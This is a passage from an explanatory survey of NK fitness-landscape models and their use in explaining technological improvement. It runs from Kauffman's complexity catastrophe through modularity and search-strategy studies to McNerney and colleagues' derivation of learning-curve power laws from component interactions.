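This gives 0.70 for K = 8, 0.67 for K = 16, 0.62 for K = 48 and 0.59 for K = 95, close to the simulated heights. N doesn't appear in the formula, so the catastrophe occurs only if K grows along with N. A product can gain components without its peaks getting lower, as long as each component still interacts with the same number of others. In the simulations with K = 4 and nearest-neighbour interactions, the height was 0.70 or 0.71 for every N from 8 to 96.

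Kauffman and Levin found that larger gene networks improved less even when they evolved by long jumps. They simulated networks evolving towards a target pattern. A random network matches half of the pattern. After 100 generations, networks of 20 genes matched 88% of it, networks of 50 genes 77%, and networks of 100 genes 67%.

"Catastrophe" is a strong word for this result, which depends on measuring performance as an average. If the components' contributions were added up instead, a larger product's total would exceed a random design's by more, but the advantage per component would still shrink. Kauffman and Levin noted that the result requires this kind of performance scale and a distribution in which very good designs are rare enough.

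With complete interaction and uniformly distributed contributions, the highest peak, the best of the 2^N designs, approaches a performance of about 0.81 as N grows. This is well above the 0.67 possible without interactions, but an adaptive walk almost never reaches such excellent designs.

### Theorems on the number and height of peaks

The simulations covered at most 96 components. In the early 2000s, two pairs of mathematicians independently proved results for fixed K as N grows without limit. Evans and Steinsaltz (2002) showed in *Estimating some features of NK fitness landscapes* that the expected number of local peaks grows exponentially with N and that their average height approaches a constant. The height of the highest peak also approaches a constant, which never decreases as K rises. The theorems confirm that local peaks don't sink while K is fixed, and that interactions don't lower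 the best possible performance.

Durrett and Limic quote exact values that Evans and Steinsaltz found for K = 1, with contributions drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The highest peak averages 1.785 per component, and a local peak averages 1.617. Without interactions, the single peak would average 1.5. An average local peak with one interaction per component is therefore better than the best design with none. The simulated heights of 0.71 for K = 2 and 0.66 for K = 0 follow the same pattern.

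For the uniform distribution that Kauffman used, Durrett and Limic could only bound the growth in the number of peaks. With K = 1, each additional component multiplies the expected number by between 1.14 and 1.21. They also proved that the logarithm of the number of peaks is approximately normally distributed, so the number varies enormously. In 1,000 simulated landscapes with N = 96 and K = 1, it ranged from 128 to about 32 million. A few landscapes with many peaks can dominate an average, so Kauffman and Weinberger's counts from ten landscapes are less reliable for small K than they look.

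The proof relies on what Durrett and Limic call cut points, which are components with one version that is better whatever the neighbouring components are. Every local peak must include that version. The searcher can therefore improve the components between two cut points without regard to the rest, much as Simon's burglar can solve the clicking dials one at a time. A large product with K = 1 thus consists of many small, separate problems. Good and bad luck largely cancel out across them, so most local peaks have nearly the same height.

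Cut points also help explain why the highest peaks lie close together, a pattern that Kauffman had seen in simulations and named the Massif Central after the French highlands. A design can be nearly as good as the best one only by solving most of the separate problems in the same way. In one simulated landscape with N = 256 and K = 1, Durrett and Limic counted about 70 trillion local peaks. A typical local peak differed from the highest one in only 40 to 75 components, and none differed in more than 120, whereas two random designs of that size differ in 128 on average.

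These proofs don't apply when K grows with N, the case in which the catastrophe occurs. *More rigorous results on the Kauffman-Levin model of evolution* proves earlier estimates of the number of local peaks in that case. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) notes the surprising fact that the expected height of the highest peak, per component, stays between two constants that don't depend on K. Chen and Tang found the exact limit of this height when K is a fixed fraction of N and contributions are normally distributed. The limit is 1.18 standard deviations of a single contribution above the average, the same as when every component interacts with every other.

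There is no Massif Central in that case. Chen and Tang proved that exponentially many designs perform nearly as well as the best, and that any two of them can differ in about half their components. Near the top, moving from one such design to another by small changes always involves a substantial loss of performance. Kauffman and Weinberger had seen the highest peaks move apart as K increased, and the theorem confirms this for the extreme they could not simulate.

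Kauffman and Weinberger also underestimated how much it matters whether components interact with their neighbours or with random others. The average correlation between designs is the same in both cases, but *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) shows that the number of peaks also depends on which components interact. Kauffman and Weinberger's own walks for K = 8 were a quarter longer with random interactions. The arrangement has an even larger effect on how hard it is to find the highest peak, which a later section covers.

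These theorems describe all the local peaks together and don't establish which one a walk will reach. A walk may be more likely to end at a higher peak, since Kauffman and Weinberger observed that higher peaks tend to be reached from a larger part of the landscape.

### From genes to technology

Kauffman and Levin were already using the bicycle as an example in 1987. Soon after the first crude bicycle was invented, they wrote, it was easy to think of many different ways to improve it. As the design got better, large improvements became hard to find, and eventually small ones did too. Kauffman and William Macready developed the comparison in a 1995 article, "Technological Evolution and Adaptive Organizations", which treats technological change as a search on a rugged landscape. The same year, in "Search Strategies for Applied Molecular Evolution", they used the NK model to compare ways of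 searching large collections of molecules for new drugs. On most landscapes, testing molecules in pools and then recombining or gradually modifying the best ones gave better results than pooling alone.

Kauffman and colleagues later applied the model to a factory, with N as the number of operations in a production process. Each operation has several possible settings, and its labour efficiency depends on its own setting and those of certain other operations. They assumed that every operation interacts with the same number of others, which they called a strong simplification.

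The random tables are harder to defend. If a designer makes a chain slightly narrower, the model replaces its contribution, and those of all the components that depend on it, with new random numbers. Altenberg compares this to pulling a card out of a house of cards, which must then be rebuilt. An engineer can usually predict at least the direction of such an effect, but in the model, knowing about chains doesn't help. The model does keep the rest of the product unchanged, so the new design's overall performance still resembles the old one's.

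Engineers also influence which components interact. Altenberg tested a biological version of this by building up simulated organisms gene by gene. He gave each new gene random interactions and kept it only if it improved performance. As performance rose, the surviving genes tended to affect few functions. The resulting peaks were several standard deviations higher than those of ordinary NK landscapes with the same pattern of interactions. If designers keep only the additions that work, their product could likewise have a much better landscape than random tables would give it, and modular design has a similar purpose.

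Kauffman and Weinberger conceded that many other families of landscapes may exist and that real landscapes have to be measured. In their main application, the immune system's gradual improvement of antibodies, they chose K to fit the data rather than measuring it. Antibodies typically improve through six to eight mutations, and the model gives walks of that length if K is about 40. With this value, the model also predicts that 1 to 2% of the variants of an early antibody are better than it, which they considered qualitatively consistent with experiments.

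The prediction that search stops is the one that most clearly conflicts with experience in technology. Lobo, Miller and Fontana (2004) point out in *Neutrality in Technological Landscapes* that firms routinely keep improving their products, whereas firms in landscape models often get stuck on mediocre designs. The paper's solution is to allow changes that leave performance the same.

The original model also allows too little improvement. Performance can't exceed 1, so an average design can at most double its performance, whereas labour per B-17 airframe fell to about a ninth of its initial level in three years. The model explains why each success makes the next one harder to find, but its walks end after too few steps to produce the long straight lines of Wright's law.

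## Ways past a local peak, 1997 to 2007

Management researchers took up the NK model in the late 1990s. Over the next ten years, they and others relaxed its assumptions about the searcher to look for ways past its local peaks. In the original model, the searcher changes one component at a time, accepts only improvements, judges each change by its effect on the whole product, and starts with no idea where the good designs are. These assumptions are false for most firms, but dropping one may only delay the end of the search.

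Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, applied the idea to how firms are organised. In his simulations, a firm's form at its founding had a lasting effect because the starting point influences which peak the firm finds. He also let the environment change, so that a form that had worked well might stop working well. Firms whose parts interacted strongly then often failed, and the survivors tended to have reoriented themselves rather than made small changes. Firms with weaker interactions could adapt step by step.

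### How far to search

Whether a design is a local peak depends on how many components a searcher can change at once. Frenken, Marengo and Valente, in *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation*, give the example of a three-component design with a performance of 0.70 that no single change can improve. Searches that change one component at a time can end there from seven of the eight possible starting designs. Changing two components together leads directly from this design to the best one, which has a performance of 0.83.

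Allowing larger changes leaves fewer local peaks but requires more attempts. With 20 fully interacting components, each design has 20 neighbours that differ in one component and 190 that differ in two. A searcher who tests both groups faces about 5,000 local peaks instead of 50,000, but needs 210 attempts instead of 20 to confirm that no improvement is left. Adding the 1,140 three-component changes reduces the number of peaks to about 780.

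In *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007) measured the benefit of being able to change two components at once on landscapes with 12 components. One searcher could change only one component per attempt, and the other could change one or two. With random interactions, the second searcher's final design was better by 2.4% of the highest peak's performance when K = 1 and by 4.0% when K = 4. Both searchers had run out of improvements by the end of the 300 periods.

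*Optimal Search on a Technology Landscape* (Kauffman, Lobo and Macready, 1998) treats how far to search as an economic decision. It builds on the production recipe model of a factory, covered in the next section. In one set of simulations, Kauffman and colleagues took three designs of 100 components each, with performances of about 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70, and sampled 5,000 variants at every distance from 1 to 100. They compared distances by the performance that about one variant in six exceeded. For the average design (0.50), the best distance fell from about 50 components to about five when they raised the interaction parameter from its lowest level, 1, to 5. For the good design (0.70), the best distance was always short.

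The formal version adds a cost, c(d), that grows with the number of components changed, d. Performance is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average design. If the current design has performance θ and the performance of neighbouring designs has a correlation of ρ, then a design at distance d has an expected performance of θρ^d and a variance of 1 − ρ^(2d). A more distant design therefore has a wider range of possible outcomes, but it is expected to keep less of the current design's advantage over the average.

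Each distance has a reservation price, the current performance at which the firm would be indifferent between paying for one test at that distance and staying put. If future gains count as much as present ones, the reservation price z is the solution of

c(d) = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where x is the performance of the tested design. The right-hand side is the expected gain from the test, with failures counted as zero. The firm tests at the distance with the highest reservation price, and it stops once its current performance is higher than all of them. This is Pandora's rule, which Martin Weitzman proved in 1979 for a searcher opening boxes with unknown contents.

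Suppose that ρ is 0.9 and that each component changed costs 0.01 standard deviations of performance. The formulas then give these values:

| Current performance | Best distance | Reservation price at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (poor) | 18 components | 0.25 |
| 0 (average) | 5 components | 0.93 |
| 2 (good) | 1 component | 2.50 |

All three firms should keep searching, because each reservation price is higher than the current performance. If searching cost ten times as much, a firm would stop at about 1.8 standard deviations above the average.

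The expected gain from testing a single change is 0.17 standard deviations for the average design, 0.09 for the good one and 0.04 for a design at 4. Kauffman and colleagues thus obtained diminishing returns without assuming, as Muth did, that every draw is independent of the current design.

Choosing the distance well speeds up the early search but doesn't prevent the slowdown. The formal model also doesn't show how a firm could escape a local peak. It represents the landscape only by probabilities, so the firm never runs out of new neighbours to draw. Weitzman's proof doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes boxes with fixed contents, and here each success changes what the firm can expect at every distance.

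### Drifting among equally good designs

A searcher can also leave a peak through small changes if some of them leave performance the same. Biologists call a connected set of equally good designs a neutral network. The searcher can move far through this network, as if along a level ridge, by changing one component at a time until it reaches a design from which it can improve again. It can't do this if it accepts only changes that improve performance.

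Lobo and colleagues tested this on NK landscapes with 100 components, each with three possible versions. They divided the performance scale into 10, 15, 20 or 25 equal layers and treated all designs in a layer as equally good. With 20 layers, for example, the searcher can't distinguish a performance of 0.61 from one of 0.64, so it may move from the better design to the worse one. The justification is that firms measure performance imprecisely. They ran 1,000 searches for each setting from random starting points, each lasting up to 10,000 attempts.

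The layers helped only on the most rugged landscapes, where neighbouring designs had a correlation of 0.2. Searchers there climbed more slowly than in an ordinary adaptive walk but ended higher, and an intermediate number of layers best balanced speed and final performance. At correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, drifting was slower and tended to lead to worse designs. An ordinary walk already does fairly well on these landscapes, while a drifting searcher wastes attempts and slips back within its layer. The performance of random designs with 100 components has a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so even the thinnest layer, at 0.04, spans more than one standard deviation.

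The design landscapes of real products seem too smooth for drifting to help. In a product with 100 components, a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring designs means that each component's contribution depends on about 79 other components. Rivkin and Siggelkow list eight published design structure matrices, which are tables showing which components or tasks affect which others. They range from a car's brake system with 13 components to a jet engine with 111, and average between 1.4 and 6.8 interactions per component. The NK formula would give correlations between neighbouring designs of 0.63 to 0.94, well above the level at which drifting helped.

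Lobo and colleagues note that their method may understate the benefit, because dividing performance into layers doesn't guarantee that equally good designs form long connected paths. Their best practical example is refactoring, in which programmers rewrite code without changing what it does. The clearer code makes later improvements possible. However, programmers usually refactor for this purpose, while the model's searcher drifts blindly. Refactoring also often changes how the parts of a program interact, which the model holds fixed.

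Other examples show only that different technologies can perform similarly. In the late 1950s, airlines flew the propeller-driven Douglas DC-7, the turboprop Lockheed Electra and the jet-powered Sud Caravelle at the same time. That doesn't mean an engineer could have turned one into another through small changes that each left performance the same.

Drifting can restart a search that has stopped, but finding a better design still takes a long time. For a ridge of length l, Lobo and colleagues estimate that the chance of not having found a better design after t steps falls as l/√t, so halving that chance takes four times as many steps. Once the searcher reaches the top layer, any remaining improvements are small.

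### Dividing the product into modules

As Simon's clicking safe suggests, a designer can instead divide the product into nearly independent groups of components, called modules. Separate teams can then improve the modules at the same time.

Designers have to guess where a product's modules are. In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) examined what happens when they guess wrong. They simulated products with 30 components in five true modules, with a few weak links between them. The firm divided the product into anything from one to 30 equal modules. In each period, each module's team tested one change and kept it if that module performed better, regardless of the effect on the others. The results are averages over 100 simulations.

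With the correct division into five modules, performance rose from about 0.5 to 0.680 after 100 periods. Without division it reached 0.663, and with 30 modules it fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. The undivided product was still improving and reached 0.685 by period 1,000. Modularity therefore made improvement faster but did not produce a better final design. Much of the speed came from making more attempts, since five teams make 500 attempts in 100 periods and a single team makes 100.

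The firm with 30 modules made 3,000 attempts and barely improved after the tenth period. Its teams kept undoing one another's work. Suppose a bicycle's gear cluster works best when it is the same generation as the chain, while the chain lasts longest when the two differ. If the chain team switches to the new chain, the cluster team responds with the new cluster. The chain team then goes back to the old chain, and the cluster team to the old cluster. The bicycle returns to its original design, although every change improved the part its team was responsible for.

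Small errors did little harm, and results with three or six modules were statistically indistinguishable from those with the correct five. Among larger errors, having too many modules did more harm than having too few. A product with too few modules improves slowly, because fewer teams work in parallel, but each team takes more of the interactions into account. Ethiraj and Levinthal concluded that designers who don't know the true structure should prefer too few modules to too many.

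They illustrate the danger with Intel's Itanium chip, on which as many as 500 people worked. Separate groups designed the modules without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When managers first combined the modules in 1996, the layout was too large to manufacture economically, and the modules kept growing. A new manufacturing process solved that problem. The engineers then tried to speed up the slowest signals, but changes in one module disrupted the timing elsewhere and forced several hundred other people to revise their work.

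Modules also let firms copy parts of one another's products. When ten simulated firms could replace a module with a better one from another firm, while still improving their own, the correctly divided product reached 0.718. Copying brought large gains at first, and small changes brought most of the later ones. Copying helps only when firms have different designs, and it makes the firms more alike. Companies rarely develop many versions themselves. Intel and Hewlett-Packard, for example, developed only one Itanium design, at an estimated cost of $5 billion.

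Frenken and colleagues defend dividing a product more finely than its interactions justify. The searcher will probably miss the best design but finds a fairly good one sooner, which may be worth more to a firm that can't wait. By contrast, Hovhannisian (2004), in *Modeling Directed Local Search Strategies on Technology Landscapes*, warns that removing interactions to make a product modular also removes helpful ones. The theorems on NK landscapes show that the best possible design is at least as good when components interact.

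Even a correct division into modules only postpones the slowdown. As each team improves its module, good changes become scarcer, just as they do in a whole product, until the module reaches a local peak and no single change can improve it.

### Why the pattern of interactions matters

Rivkin and Siggelkow asked whether it matters which components interact when the total number of interactions stays the same. They compared ten patterns of interaction on landscapes with 12 components. The table gives the averages for six patterns at K = 2. The last column shows how much better the final design is when the searcher can change up to two components at once instead of only one, as a percentage of the highest peak's performance.

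| Pattern | Local peaks | Searches reaching the highest peak | Benefit of two-component changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised: a few components affect almost all others | 3.4 | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| Hierarchical: components affect only those below them, starting from the top | 4.9 | 42.2% | 2.8% |
| Random | 10.7 | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Local: each component depends on its neighbours in a row | 14.0 | 24.2% | 4.5% |
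| Modular: four separate groups of three | 14.9 | 28.9% | 5.7% |
| Dependent: a few components depend on almost all others | 129.0 | 3.3% | 6.8% |

The dependent pattern has nearly 40 times as many peaks as the centralised pattern, although the two are mirror images. In the centralised pattern, three components affect others and the other nine affect only themselves. Once the designer has chosen versions of the three, each of the nine has one version that is clearly better, so there can be at most eight local peaks, one for each combination of versions of the three.

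In the dependent pattern, nine components each make a contribution that depends only on their own version. Alone, these nine would produce a smooth landscape with a single peak. The other three depend on almost everything, so any change gives them new random contributions. This adds bumps all over the smooth landscape, and Rivkin and Siggelkow compare these bumps to the dimples on a golf ball.

Across 450 landscapes with K = 3, each additional component that affected no others was associated with about four fewer peaks, and each additional component that no others affected was associated with about 20 more. Together, the numbers of these two kinds of component explained 89% of the variation in the number of peaks. Designers can therefore make a product easier to improve, without reducing the number of interactions between its components, by letting a few early choices set the conditions for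 the rest.

The modular pattern has more local peaks than the random one, but the number of peaks measures difficulty only for a searcher who ignores the product's structure. A group of three fully interacting components has two local peaks on average. Any combination of the groups' peaks is a peak of the whole product, so four groups give about 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. A searcher who doesn't know about the groups gains little from them, but one who does can find the highest peak in 32 attempts by testing the eight combinations in each group.

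Rivkin and Siggelkow also generated landscapes from two of the published matrices. Landscapes for the brake system averaged 61.2 peaks, compared with 53.0 for random interactions, and those for a Kodak cartridge project averaged 57.6, compared with 53.3. The true differences are probably larger, because the random landscapes had slightly more interactions than the real designs. These figures rely on the NK model's random contributions, since the matrices show which components interact but not how strongly.

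A favourable pattern makes a search more likely to end at a good design, but it doesn't keep the search going. Even in the centralised pattern, nearly half of the searches stopped below the highest peak, and the rest reached it and could improve no further.

### Thinking before testing

Engineers usually have some idea of what will work before they build anything. In *Looking forward and looking backward*, Gavetti and Levinthal (2000) represented such ideas as a mental model that includes only some of a design's components. Winter, Cattani and Dorsch explain in *The Value of Moderate Obsession* that the searcher knows the average performance of all the designs that fit each option in the mental model. The searcher moves directly to the best option and then improves the remaining details through local search.

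The bicycle example from the previous section shows how this can help. Suppose the searcher thinks only about the gear cluster. The four designs with the old cluster have an average performance of 0.43, and the four with the new cluster average 0.55, so the searcher starts with the new one. If the chain and derailleur are chosen at random, an adaptive walk from there has a 92% chance of reaching the best bicycle, compared with 75% from a completely random start. The mental model is crude, since it ignores two of the three parts, and the searcher can still go back to the old cluster.

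Gavetti and Levinthal found that even crude mental models were a powerful guide to early search. Such models should help least on the most rugged landscapes. A mental model that covers four of 20 components has 16 options, each representing 65,536 designs. If the components don't interact, the averages for these options have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If every component interacts with every other, the good and bad designs within each option almost cancel out. The standard deviation is then only about 0.00025, so the best option is hardly better than the others.

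The assumptions are also generous. The searcher's averages are correct, although no engineer could measure 65,536 designs, and the firm can switch to a very different design at no extra cost. In practice, a firm that knows roughly where the better designs are can still find them hard to reach. Winter and colleagues describe how the cash register maker NCR bought an electronics company in 1953 but moved from mechanical to electronic machines only many years later, in a severe competitive crisis.

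Winter and colleagues propose an alternative model in which firms move only in small steps and each has a fixed preferred direction, such as making circuits ever smaller. On rugged landscapes, firms did best when they gave this direction moderate weight alongside the immediate gain from each step. A preferred direction can carry a firm past places where immediate gains alone would stop it, but a firm that gives it too much weight ignores useful evidence.

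Experience with other products can also provide a starting point. Farjoun (2008) summarises work by Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin in which managers recall similar situations, adopt the broad policies that worked in them, and then search locally from there.

Hovhannisian objects that in Gavetti and Levinthal's model, thinking affects only the first move, after which the search is the same as in the original NK model. A competent chess player thinks several moves ahead throughout the game. In Hovhannisian's model, the searcher looks for the best design within a certain distance, takes one step towards it even if that step lowers performance, and then looks again. This searcher can cross a valley, and Hovhannisian argues that it can find the highest peak without perfect foresight.

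Looking ahead requires the searcher to evaluate more designs. With 20 components, there are 210 designs within two changes of the current one and 21,699 within five. If imagining a design takes much less work than building it, looking ahead can greatly reduce the number of physical attempts, but the number of evaluations still rises steeply with the distance.

A single mental model therefore gives the searcher a better start and postpones the slowdown. Once the searcher has chosen the best option, the model is no further help, and the remaining improvements must come from details it leaves out. To prevent the slowdown, the searcher would have to keep improving their understanding along with the design, much as basic research keeps supplying better plants to breed from in Evenson and Kislev's model.

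## From component interactions to an improvement rate, 2000 to 2011

None of these additions to the NK model explains the long straight lines of Wright's law, because the searches still end. Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues (2000) addressed the law more directly in *The production recipes approach to modeling technological innovation*, which treats learning on the factory floor as a search among interacting operations.

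Economic theory usually describes a technology by its inputs and outputs. Auerswald and colleagues added the recipe, a complete description of the engineering process. Their model includes recipes that nobody has discovered yet, and a firm gets better with practice by moving from one recipe to a cheaper one. Replacing one operation also changes the costs of the operations that interact with it.

The model has six parameters. McNerney and colleagues later kept two of them and fixed the other four.

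| Parameter | Value in the later model |
|---|---|
| Number of operations | n, kept as a parameter |
| Number of interactions per operation | kept, as the connectivity d |
| Possible versions of each operation | unlimited |
| Operations the firm chooses to change per attempt | one |
| Units produced per attempt | one |
| Length of the production run | unlimited |

Some of these parameters affect the shape of the learning curve more than others. Ten operations with five versions each give 5^10 recipes, or about ten million, so improvement must eventually end and the curve flatten. A short production run may show only the beginning of the curve. By contrast, making 100 units per attempt instead of one shifts the whole curve to the right on logarithmic scales without changing its slope.

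Auerswald and colleagues simulated the model and reported how the learning curves changed with the parameters. With the right values, the simulated curves matched observed ones. This is only modest support for the model, because six adjustable parameters can fit many curves, and matching them doesn't explain why one product improves faster than another. According to McNerney and colleagues, the simulated curves appeared to be power laws under some circumstances. A simulation can't show whether such a curve remains a power law or what its exponent depends on.

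### One attempt in the simplified model

McNerney, Farmer, Redner and Trancik simplified the recipe model until they could derive the slope. They published the result in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2011, two years after the preprint. In their model, a product has n components, and its cost is the sum of the components' costs.

A design structure matrix (DSM) records the interactions between components in a table with a row and a column for each component. A mark in row i and column j means that changing component j affects component i. The diagonal is always full, because changing a component affects its own cost. Engineers already used such tables to manage large projects. Scientific American's *The Design Structure Matrix* gives the example of getting a thousand engineers to agree on the design of a complex product.

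Each attempt has four steps:

1. The searcher picks a component at random.
2. The searcher looks up in the DSM which components the change affects.
3. Each affected component, including the chosen one, receives a new cost drawn at random from a fixed distribution.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the searcher keeps all of them. Otherwise the searcher keeps none.

Changing a bicycle's rear sprockets also affects the chain, the gear lever and the derailleur, so the sprockets have a connectivity of four, counting the sprockets themselves. Suppose these four parts cost $40, $15, $20 and $50 respectively, for a total of $125. If an attempt draws new costs of $30, $25, $15 and $45, it succeeds because the total falls to $115, even though the chain becomes more expensive. If the new derailleur cost $60 instead, the total would be $130, and the searcher would reject all four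 changes, including the cheaper sprockets and lever.

### Deriving the power law

In the simplest case, every component has the same connectivity, d. The searcher must find d new costs that are low enough together, which becomes much harder as d rises. If every cost up to some maximum is equally likely, one draw in ten is below a tenth of the maximum. Two draws are both that low one time in a hundred, and three draws are all that low one time in a thousand.

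The condition for success actually concerns the sum of the new costs. Suppose that the product starts with a total cost of 1, divided equally among its n components, and that new costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/n. For two components, the possible pairs of new costs fill a square, and the pairs that add up to less than the current sum, C, fill a triangle in one corner. For three components, the successful draws fill a pyramid in the corner of a cube. Dividing the volume of the corner by the volume of the whole gives the chance of success:

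p = (nC)^d / d!

The new sum, when it is lower, averages d/(d+1) of the old one, so a success saves C/(d+1) on average. If all components cost about the same, the affected group accounts for a share d/n of the total cost c, so C = dc/n. Multiplying the chance of success by the average saving gives

dc/dt = −K · c^(d+1), with K = d^(d+1) / (n · (d+1)!).

Here K is a constant that sets the pace of the search. It is unrelated to the K of the NK model, which counts interactions.

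The same steps work for other values of the difficulty exponent γ. The chance that one draw costs less than some low level x is then proportional to x^γ, and the chance that d draws add up to less than C is proportional to C^(γd). A success saves C/(γd+1) on average. The general equation is therefore

dc/dt = −K · c^(γd+1),

where McNerney and colleagues give the constant as

K = (1/n) · d^(γd+1) · γ^d · B(γ, 2) · B(γ, γ+2) · … · B(γ, (d−1)γ+2).

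B is the Beta function, a standard integral of a product of powers. When γ = 1, the formula reduces to the simpler one above. The paper's text places component costs between 0 and 1, but these formulas fit costs drawn between 0 and 1/n. The difference changes K but not the exponent.

The equation implies that c^(−γd) rises by the same amount, γdK, with every attempt. Solving for c gives

c(t) = c(0) · (1 + t/t₀)^(−1/(γd)), with t₀ = 1 / (γd · K · c(0)^(γd)).

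Once the number of attempts t is much larger than t₀, cost falls as t^(−1/(γd)), so the improvement exponent α is 1/(γd). A group of d interacting components therefore improves like a single component in Muth's model with a difficulty exponent of γd.

The number of components, n, doesn't appear in the exponent, so the eventual slope is the same for a product with ten components as for one with a thousand. Doubling n halves K and doubles t₀, because the searcher spreads the same attempts over twice as many components, so the initial bend in the curve lasts longer. The slope depends strongly on d, as these values for γ = 1 show.

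| Connectivity (d) | Improvement exponent (α) | Progress ratio | Increase in total attempts that halves cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 1/2 | 70.7% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 1/3 | 79.4% | 8-fold |
| 4 | 1/4 | 84.1% | 16-fold |
| 6 | 1/6 | 89.1% | 64-fold |
| 10 | 1/10 | 93.3% | 1,024-fold |

The typical progress ratio of 80% therefore doesn't require very cheap versions of a component to be especially rare. To produce this ratio, γ has to be about 3 if components don't interact, but only 1 if each component affects itself and two others.

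### A product with ten components

Suppose that a product has ten components, that each one affects itself and one other, and that γ = 1. Then

K = 2³ / (10 · 3!) = 8/60 = 4/30, and t₀ = 1 / (2 · 4/30) = 3.75.

With a starting cost of 1, the cost after t attempts is 1/√(1 + t/3.75). The chance that the next attempt succeeds is 2c².

| Attempts so far | Cost | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
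|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.190 | 1 in 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 1 in 134 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 1 in 1,334 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 1 in 133,000 |

Increasing the number of attempts from a thousand to a million lowers the cost from 0.061 to 0.0019, a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the components didn't interact, the same increase would lower it by a factor of 1,000.

A successful attempt cuts the pair's cost by a third on average, and the pair makes up a fifth of the total cost, so each success lowers the total by about a fifteenth. By these formulas, each doubling of attempts produces about five successes, which together lower the total cost by 29%.

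The formulas are unreliable at the very beginning. They give an initial chance of success of 2 × 1² = 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The first attempt is actually certain to succeed, because both components start at their highest possible cost. The error arises because the triangle used in the derivation fits inside its square only once the pair costs less than the maximum for one component, which is half the pair's starting cost. The error grows with connectivity, and for d = 4 the formula gives an initial chance of about 10.7.

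McNerney and colleagues compared the solution with simulations of 10 and 30 components, with connectivities of 1 and 4. The solution correctly predicted the long-run slope in each case. It predicted the length of the initial bend well for low connectivity but underestimated it for high connectivity. Its predicted costs were consistently somewhat higher than the simulated average, as are those from the rough equation in Muth's model.

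### When some components affect more than others

In real products, some components are connected to more components than others. A component can become cheaper when the searcher picks it directly or picks another component that affects it. In the long run, its improvement depends on the smallest group of components that can be changed together to improve it, because attempts that change small groups succeed far more often once costs are low.

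Consider three components in which the first affects only itself, the second affects itself and the first, and the third affects all three. The DSM looks like this:

| | Change component 1 | Change component 2 | Change component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on component 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Effect on component 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Effect on component 3 | no | no | yes |
| Connectivity | 1 | 2 | 3 |

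All three kinds of attempt can improve component 1, and its smallest group is component 1 alone. The smallest group for component 2 has two members. Only an attempt that changes all three components can improve component 3, so its smallest group has three.

With γ = 1, the costs of components 1, 2 and 3 typically fall in proportion to 1/t, 1/√t and 1/t^(1/3). Ignoring constants, a million attempts reduce them to about a millionth, a thousandth and a hundredth of their starting levels. Component 3 then makes up most of the cost, so the product can improve only as fast as component 3 does.

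The design complexity, d*, is therefore the largest of these smallest groups. If d_j is the connectivity of component j, then

d* = max over i of (min over j of d_j), where j runs over the components that affect i.

The improvement exponent becomes α = 1/(γd*). When all components have the same connectivity, d* equals d. McNerney and colleagues argue for the general formula using this reasoning about bottlenecks, and report that the formula gave the correct long-run rate in every case they studied.

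In the example, d* is 3. If a designer stops component 3 from affecting component 1, perhaps by standardising the connection between them, component 3 affects only itself and component 2. Every component can then improve through a group of at most two, so d* falls to 2 and the progress ratio improves from 79% to 71%. If the designer instead stops component 2 from affecting component 1, d* stays at 3 because component 3 is still the bottleneck. Removing interactions raises the long-run rate of improvement only if it shrinks the groups that hold back the slowest components.

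Oddly, the formula also implies that adding an interaction can make a product improve faster. If the designer keeps the existing interactions and makes component 1 affect component 3 as well, then component 3 can improve with only component 1 changing alongside it, and d* again falls to 2. This happens because the model treats every interaction as another opportunity to draw a new cost. In practice, changing one part in a way that disturbs another is seldom a good way to make the other part cheaper.

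### Steady and jerky progress

Products with the same long-run rate can improve very differently along the way. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each, with γ = 1.

In the steadiest design, four of the seven components share the highest value, 2. These four eventually account for nearly all of the cost. Because they usually improve at different times, their combined cost falls fairly smoothly, and the fluctuations remain roughly proportional to the average cost.

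In the most erratic design, the smallest group that can improve component 7 has four members, while no other component needs a group larger than two. Component 7 comes to dominate the cost, which then falls in large drops separated by long flat stretches. A third design, in which two components dominate, shows intermediate behavior.

The size of the drops follows from the rule for accepting changes. By the time component 7 dominates, the three other members of its group cost almost nothing, so the group's total cost is nearly equal to that of component 7. An attempt succeeds only if the four new costs add up to less than this total, and on average each of them is then a fifth of it. The total therefore falls by only about 20% at first, because the other three components have become much more expensive. Attempts on smaller groups soon make those three cheap again, which leaves component 7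 at a fifth of its former cost. Each new attempt on the whole group is then 5⁴, or 625, times less likely to succeed than before.

After such a success, the product briefly improves faster than its long-run rate because components in smaller groups make up much of the cost. This affects the lucky runs most. McNerney and colleagues found that, among the 50,000 runs, the most expensive outcomes reached the predicted slope early, while the cheapest outcomes in some designs took much longer.

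In a 2009 conference version of the work, McNerney and colleagues predicted in general terms that a product's design may influence both its average rate of improvement and the uncertainty around that rate. A historical cost record corresponds to a single run of the model, so for a product with one severe bottleneck, a long period without progress is weak evidence that improvement has ended or that its long-run rate has changed. The slope measured over a decade or two may also be far from 1/(γd*), even if the model is right.

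### Longer waits instead of local peaks

Unlike the NK model, the 2011 model has no local peaks where a search must stop, because each component has an unlimited number of versions and every attempt draws new costs. The searcher therefore always has some chance of drawing a cheaper combination. In the ten-component example, that chance is still one in 133,000 after a million attempts. Interactions between components lengthen the wait for an improvement, and the wait grows fast enough to flatten the power law.

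The model thus produces the long straight lines of Wright's law only if new versions never run out. As in Muth's model, there must also be no minimum cost, such as that of raw materials or energy, to flatten the curve.

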